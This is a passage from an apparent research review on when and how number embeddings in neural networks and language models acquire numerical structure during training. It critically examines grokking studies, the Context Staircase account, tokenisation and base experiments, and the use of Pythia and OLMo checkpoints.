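An intervention could test whether the separable last-digit classes help the first model learn addition. One could make two copies of the model and remove nine dimensions from the embeddings of each. In the first copy, these would be the dimensions that separate the average embeddings of the ten classes. In the second, they would be random dimensions with similar variance. If the first copy then learned addition more slowly than the second, it would be much more likely that the separable classes help.

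### Repeating the intervention across checkpoints

At early checkpoints, the model can't yet add, so removing something useful can't lower its accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues therefore started at step 23,000, the earliest Pythia-6.9B checkpoint with good arithmetic, and repeated their neuron experiment every 10,000 steps until step 143,000. At each checkpoint, they identified the relevant neurons again and disabled those that matched the problem. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen arithmetic neurons. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint tested.

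The experiment shows that the same kind of mechanism supported arithmetic throughout the period it covers, but that period starts after 16 per cent of training, when much of the structure in the number vectors could already be in place. The experiment also tested each checkpoint only on problems it solved correctly, so the problems may have become harder as the model improved. Using the same problems at every checkpoint would avoid this.

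A measure based on logits works even when the model's answer is wrong. Let $r$ be the correct answer to the original problem and $r'$ the answer that the intervention should produce. With $\ell$ for logits before the intervention and $\ell^*$ for logits after it, the effect is

$$\big[\ell^*(r')-\ell^*(r)\big]-\big[\ell(r')-\ell(r)\big].$$

This equals the change in the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. It can detect a shift towards $r'$ even when neither answer is the model's most probable output, and it is unaffected by an equal rise in both logits. Nikankin and colleagues used relative changes in probability to locate important components. Their measure also works for unlikely answers but can give them too much weight, because a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100 per cent.

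As a reference, researchers should also swap the number's entire vector at each checkpoint. If replacing the whole vector for 3 with the one for 5 has no effect, the model doesn't yet use the number in this task, and the experiment can't test any particular direction. If the full swap works but shifting the vector along the number line works no better than shifting it in random directions, the model probably relies on something else in the vector. Researchers should refit the number line's direction and spacing at every checkpoint, because a shift of fixed length may equal half a unit at one checkpoint and three units at another.

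Easier tasks let researchers test earlier checkpoints, because a model may continue "3, 4, 5," correctly long before it can add. Researchers can also change numbers in ordinary text and measure how the probabilities of the following words change, which doesn't require the model to answer anything correctly.

Published work has done only parts of this for numbers. Nikankin and colleagues tested neurons rather than directions in number vectors. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares checkpoints from after pre-training. It uses the log probability of the correct answer to measure how reasoning text from one checkpoint affects another. Its interventions on a learned subspace for carrying digits did not support a simple account of how the checkpoints differ, but the paper notes that this doesn't mean the information is absent. No published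 study appears to have changed number vectors along a line or circle at successive pre-training checkpoints, so it is unknown whether models begin to use such structure as soon as it forms.

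## When numerical structure appears in training

Most of the evidence on when numerical structure forms comes from small models trained on arithmetic. Researchers control how often each number occurs in the training data and which answers go with it, so they can often explain why a pattern formed. Only a few measurements come from models trained on text.

### Grokking and progress measures

Some networks first memorise the sums in their training set and begin to solve new ones only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) attributes this late generalisation to structured embeddings, in which the numbers are arranged in order or in a circle. Depending on the training settings, the paper's networks generalised promptly, generalised late, only memorised, or failed to learn even the training set. Structured embeddings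 formed only in networks that generalised, whether promptly or late.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The transformer placed the numbers on circles and added them by rotation. Progress measures that tracked this mechanism directly changed gradually before accuracy on new sums jumped. Accuracy can jump well after the structure begins to form, so the jump is a poor way to date the structure's onset. Fu and colleagues describe the structure in this experiment as appearing abruptly, but that description fits the accuracy better than the mechanism.

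### How answers alone can put numbers in order

In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) asked which statistics of the training data the embeddings of numbers reflect at each stage of training. Their simplest network adds the 128-dimensional embeddings of two numbers, applies an activation function and compares the result with an output embedding for each possible answer. They trained it on every pair of numbers from 1 to $N$.

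One paper describes each number by a series of "probability signatures". The zeroth-order signature is the distribution of answers that occur with the number, whatever the other input is. The first-order signature is the joint distribution of the answer and one other input token, and each higher order adds another token. In the paper's experiments, the embeddings matched the zeroth-order signature early in training and higher-order signatures later. The paper calls this progression the Context Staircase.

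Addition shows how the simplest signature can produce a number line. With $N=40$, the number 3 goes with the answers 4 to 43, each equally often, and the number 4 goes with 5 to 44. These two numbers share 39 of their 40 answers. In general, the cosine similarity of two zeroth-order signatures is

$$\cos(a,b)=1-\frac{|a-b|}{N},$$

which is 0.975 for neighbours and 0.025 for 1 and 40. Moving up by one number removes the lowest answer and adds a new highest one, so every step has the same length and is perpendicular to all the others. This is the random-walk arrangement described earlier, so PCA gives the same ordered axis and arch.

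In a run with $N=20$, the embeddings had this band of similarity after 100 epochs (passes through the training data). PCA also put them in order. But the order came from the overlap between lists of answers, and training did not require the network to represent 4 as a larger quantity than 3.

The arrangement of the embeddings depends on the operation. For the absolute difference $|x_1-x_2|$, 1 and 20 each occur exactly once with every answer from 0 to 19, so their signatures are identical even though they are at opposite ends of the range. The heat map of the embeddings therefore has an X shape instead of a single band. For multiplication, the embeddings form clusters such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and {3, 6, 12}, whose members differ only by factors of 2. The signature of 8 has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that of 16 but only 0.1 with that of 9, because 8 and 9 share few multiples.

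Even a task that requires comparing quantities may produce representations with no numerical order. Yao and colleagues consider inputs made up of two numbers and a cue that asks for either the larger or the smaller one. A number's zeroth-order signature has a peak at the number itself and the same low value everywhere else, so any two different numbers are equally similar. Adding the signatures of the two numbers and the cue still gives the right answer. The two numbers contribute equal peaks, and the cue for "larger" adds $(2y-1)/N^2$ to the score for each possible answer $y$. With $N=9$ and the inputs 3 and 8, the cue adds 0.06 to the score for 3 and 0.19 to the score for 8, so 8 gets the highest score. The researchers offer this as one possible solution and don't claim that trained networks use it.

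### From a line to odd and even

In a longer run on addition with $N=40$, the embeddings later split into two groups, one for odd numbers and one for even. Early in training, the embeddings' cosine similarities had a correlation close to 1 with those of the zeroth-order signatures, but this correlation then fell substantially. After that, the first-order signatures fitted better.

The better fit is weaker evidence than it looks. A first-order signature is a table of answers against other inputs, so the researchers first reduced it to a vector by giving each other input $j$ a weight $v_j$. For addition, the cosine between two reduced signatures is then

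$$\frac{\sum_j v_j\,v_{j+\Delta}}{\sum_j v_j^2},\qquad \Delta=a-b .$$

Equal weights reproduce the zeroth-order signature and its line. Weights that alternate between +1 and −1 give $(-1)^\Delta(1-|\Delta|/N)$, which separates odd differences from even ones. Because Yao and colleagues chose the best weights again at each epoch, the first-order signature could fit either arrangement and many others. They tested each fit on held-out pairs of numbers, but the training data usually included other pairs with the same difference. The fall in the zeroth-order correlation is better evidence of a change because that comparison has no adjustable weights. Yao and colleagues also tracked fixed sets of weights, and agreement with the alternating set increased during training.

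The odd/even split is only one possible outcome. Across ten random seeds with the same data and settings, the late embeddings matched waves of different frequencies. The search for the best match covered only periods shorter than four, so it would have returned a short period for any seed. These runs support the claim that a line forms early and finer structure follows, but they don't show that the finer structure is usually an odd/even split.

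### When the simplest statistic carries no information

Modular addition lacks the information that produces the early line. In the task $x_1+x_2+1 \bmod 40$, each number occurs with every answer equally often, so all numbers have the same zeroth-order signature. The embeddings first became almost parallel, and the network made little progress on the task. They later formed a ring in steps of 19 (1, 20, 39, 18 and so on).

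This ring is a circle with a period of $40/19\approx2.1$. Adding 1 to a number moves it almost halfway round, so consecutive numbers are nearly opposite each other. Adding 19 moves it $19\times19/40=9.025$ turns, so it ends one fortieth of a turn from where it started. A Fourier spectrum would detect this structure, but a search for a number line would miss it.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the uninformative statistic causes the delay by using the numbers 1 to 20 and varying the modulus. When the modulus divides 20, all remainders are equally common and the signatures are identical. In those cases the network needed thousands of epochs to reach 95 per cent accuracy on its training data, while other moduli typically took a few hundred. Networks with fixed random embeddings also learned faster at first than those with trainable ones, presumably because the fixed embeddings kept the numbers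 distinct while the trainable ones became parallel.

This delay differs from grokking, in which a model gets its training examples right while still failing on new ones. This network initially failed on its training examples too. The arithmetic experiments held out no pairs, so they can't show when the network learned a rule that extends to new sums.

Numerical structure can form without being useful. A network with attention but no feed-forward layer developed a clear modular arrangement in its embeddings, yet it never solved modular addition. The researchers attribute the failure to the layers after the embeddings, which could not turn the arrangement into answers.

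### The gradient argument

The explanation for the staircase comes from the gradient, which determines how each training step changes an embedding. Let $w_a$ be the embedding of the number $a$ and $u_y$ the output embedding of the answer $y$, and suppose that the activation function is $c_1z+c_2z^2+\dots$. For two inputs, the part of the gradient that raises the scores of correct answers moves $w_a$ in proportion to

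$$c_1\sum_y P(y\mid a)\,u_y\;+\;2c_2\sum_{y,b}P(y,b\mid a)\,(w_a+w_b)\odot u_y\;+\;\dots,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

The first sum depends only on the answers that go with $a$, which is the zeroth-order signature. The output embeddings start out random and nearly perpendicular, so two numbers that share many answers move in similar directions. The second sum also depends on the other input $b$, but it has an extra embedding as a factor, so it is roughly a hundred times smaller if the embedding entries are around 0.01. As the embeddings grow, the second sum becomes similar in size to the first, and the context begins to influence their arrangement.

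Yao and colleagues quantify this for initial weights with a standard deviation of $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is the input dimension of each weight matrix. A term with $m$ context tokens then starts out about $d^{m\gamma}$ times smaller. For $d=128$, one context token makes a term about 11 times smaller if $\gamma=0.5$, a common scale for weight matrices, and 128 times smaller if $\gamma=1$. Their analysis assumes $\gamma$ above 0.5, which they call small initialisation. They report no run with ordinary initialisation, so it is unknown how distinct the stages would be in a model such as Pythia.

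The argument also fits some activation functions better than others. The main experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Its slope is 0 or 1 however small the input is, so shrinking all the embeddings doesn't weaken the influence of context in the way the formula describes. The researchers approximate ReLU by a polynomial near zero, but fitting it over a smaller range requires larger coefficients for the higher powers, which offsets the suppression. The formula therefore doesn't fully explain the early line observed in these networks.

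A separate experiment used pure powers, $z^K$, for which the expansion is exact. The task was to add two, three or four numbers modulo 50, where only the signature that includes every input distinguishes the numbers. According to the theory, a network can use that signature only if $K$ is at least the number of inputs. Networks below this limit failed to learn the task at all, and those at or above it succeeded.

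### What the language-model run adds

To test whether something similar happens with text, Yao and colleagues trained a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English. In text, the counterpart of the zeroth-order signature is the distribution of tokens that immediately follow a given token. For the 200 most frequent tokens, the correlation between the cosine similarities of their embeddings and those of their next-token distributions rose rapidly from nearly zero, peaked near the start of training and then settled at a lower level. A weighted first-order signature, fitted to some of these tokens, also predicted similarities among the others with low error.

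The run supports the idea that embeddings reflect simple statistics first, and the starting value near zero shows that the arrangement was not present at initialisation. The run didn't test number embeddings separately. The researchers computed the next-token distributions for numbers directly from the corpus, and PCA placed these along a continuous curve in roughly numerical order.

A language model could therefore acquire an early number line just from the tokens that follow each number. Numbers up to 31 can come before a month's name, for instance, but larger ones rarely do. However, the curve describes the text, and the study doesn't show that the model's number embeddings followed it. Testing this would require repeating the comparison at successive checkpoints with only number tokens and checking the result against token frequency.

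### Growth curves in a text-trained model

Fu and colleagues followed number embeddings through training on text, in a transformer with about 300 million parameters. For periods of 2, 5 and 10, they tracked the total Fourier power and how accurately a linear probe predicted a number's remainder when divided by the period. Both increased smoothly from the start of training. They suggest that the structure builds up continuously because the model keeps encountering each number in varied contexts and has no fixed set of examples to memorise.

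The two curves may have different causes. As described earlier, resampling the numbers by frequency preserved the Fourier spikes but not the separable classes. The growing power could therefore come largely from frequency, while the growing accuracy must reflect something about context. The power is also a total rather than a share, so it would grow if all the number vectors became longer without changing their arrangement. Dividing it by the total variance at each checkpoint would remove this effect.

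Probe accuracy is the better measure of onset here because each probe was tested on numbers it was not trained on, but the evidence is limited to one training run. The model trained on resampled numbers controls for frequency only at the end of training, because the paper doesn't show that model's probe accuracy over time.

### Addition with long and short numbers

Training the same kind of transformer on addition alone gave less uniform results. Fu and colleagues trained from random weights with two seeds each for Muon and AdamW. The Llama-3 tokeniser encodes each number in the 3-digit addition problems as one token, and each number being added in the 9-digit problems as up to three.

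| | 9-digit addition | 3-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers added | 1 to 9 digits | All pairs with a sum up to 999 |
| Repetition of sums | Very rare | About 1,000 times each |
| Fourier spectrum | The same for both optimisers | Varies with optimiser and seed |
| Kappa for periods 2, 5 and 10 | Near 100% | Near chance |
| Last digit read from an angle | 84% correct | 11% correct |

Accuracy on 9-digit sums rose smoothly for both training and test problems. On 3-digit sums, the model trained with AdamW grokked with only one of two seeds, and its test accuracy jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens. With the other seed, it never got all its training sums right, and its test accuracy stayed at chance.

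Even the model that grokked had no separable last-digit classes. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' earlier result, in which an addition-only model solved most test sums without the usual Fourier spikes. A model can learn to add short numbers in more than one way, so correct answers don't show when decimal structure appears.

The proposed reason for the difference is that long sums force the model to calculate remainders. For 412,700 + 300,456, the last tokens give 700 + 456 = 1,156, so the model must output 156 and carry 1. In general,

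$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are tokens in the same position and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, which is 0 or 1. The formula assumes that the tokens line up from the right, as they do here. A 3-digit sum with an answer below 1,000 never wraps round, so nothing in the data favours one modulus over another.

This explains why the model needs remainders after division by 1,000, but not why periods of 2, 5 and 10 stand out. Fu and colleagues argue that the task requires high power at the harmonics of period 1,000, which leads to power at the periods that divide 1,000. But for the numbers from 0 to 999, those harmonics include every frequency except zero, so high power there only means that the number vectors vary a lot, whatever their pattern. Yao and colleagues' modular task also shows that a network can calculate remainders using a period that doesn't divide the modulus.

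Another comparison kept the numbers at six digits and changed only the tokeniser. The model developed the usual spectrum and separable classes when tokens held up to three digits, but neither when most numbers were single tokens. This is good evidence that tokenisation matters. However, the second tokeniser also needs hundreds of thousands of number tokens, so each one receives far fewer updates, which could explain part of the failure.

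### Bases 10, 15 and 16

The periods also depend on how the numbers are written. Fu and colleagues trained models on 6-digit addition in three bases and probed their embeddings.

| Base | Factors | Separable remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 × 5 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | None |

The results for bases 10 and 15 are strong evidence that the periods come from the notation rather than the quantities. Token frequency is an unlikely cause because randomly drawn sums don't favour round numbers the way ordinary text does.

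The researchers explain the failure in base 16 with the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine the remainder after division by 10, so a model can work on the two parts independently. Since 16 is a power of a single prime, it has no such split. But parity is still an easy subproblem in base 16, because whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each number is odd. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out separable odd and even classes in base 16.

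One failed base is also too little evidence for a rule about factors. Bases 12 and 14 split into independent parts, while 9 and 25 don't, so comparing them would test the rule directly. The paper doesn't report how accurately the base-16 model added, so it may not have learned the task.

### Why the runs disagree

The experiments used different safeguards, which limits how far one can compare their timing.

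| Runs | Untrained baseline | Held-out numbers | Training seeds | Frequency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, arithmetic | Not reported separately | No, only pairs | Ten, compared late in training | All inputs equally frequent |
| Yao and colleagues, text | Correlation starts near zero | Held-out tokens for the first-order fit | One | None |
| Fu and colleagues, text | Curves begin at the start of training | Yes | One | Resampled text, final model only |
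| Fu and colleagues, addition | Chance level | Yes | Two per optimiser | No preference for round numbers |

Whether learning looks gradual or sudden seems to depend more on repetition than on whether the data are arithmetic or text. The 3-digit task has 500,500 sums, few enough to memorise, and one of its runs grokked. The 9-digit task has so many sums that memorising them would not help with new ones, and its accuracy rose as smoothly as the probe accuracy did in the text-trained model. The progress measures for modular addition suggest that the underlying structure can develop gradually even when accuracy on sums jumps.

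There is no such explanation for the order in which lines and periods appear, because the studies measured different things. Yao and colleagues saw a line form before a short period in ordinary addition, but saw no early line in modular addition. Fu and colleagues measured only periods in their text-trained model, so a number line could have formed before, after or at the same time.

There is also reason to expect a different order in text, because the gradient for a number's embedding scales with how often the number occurs. Frequency is equal for all inputs in the arithmetic tasks, but in text round numbers are more common than their neighbours, so their vectors should move faster from the first updates. This difference alone could produce a period of 10 before the model has learned much about context. Separable last-digit classes would need more than frequency and could come later.

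### Public checkpoints

A brief literature search found no study that measures the order of number vectors across Pythia or OLMo checkpoints, though one may exist. Of the studies described earlier, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* and *Crosscoding Through Time* follow both families through training but don't track number order. AlQuabeh and colleagues and *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* examine numbers only in finished models. The peak in linguistic structure at about 15 per cent of Pythia's training concerns words, so it doesn't show when numerical structure appears.

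Pythia is better suited than OLMo to detecting a number line early in training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that OLMo-2-7B has no public checkpoint at initialisation or before 0.63 billion training tokens. Pythia has ten checkpoints within that span, from step 0 to step 256. Olmo 3 has a step-0 checkpoint, which *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses to study word structure and meaning, but the next checkpoint comes much later. For OLMo 2, one could initialise a new model of the same design as a baseline. This would show what structure random vectors have by chance, but not whether the trained vectors retain traces of their own starting values.

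A result from one model family would need checking in another. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) applied the same analysis to seven checkpoints of Olmo 3 and eleven of Apertus, another open model. Its average measure of depth fell over training in Olmo 3 and rose in Apertus, with reversals in both. The paper presents these curves as descriptions of two training runs, not as evidence of a general trend.
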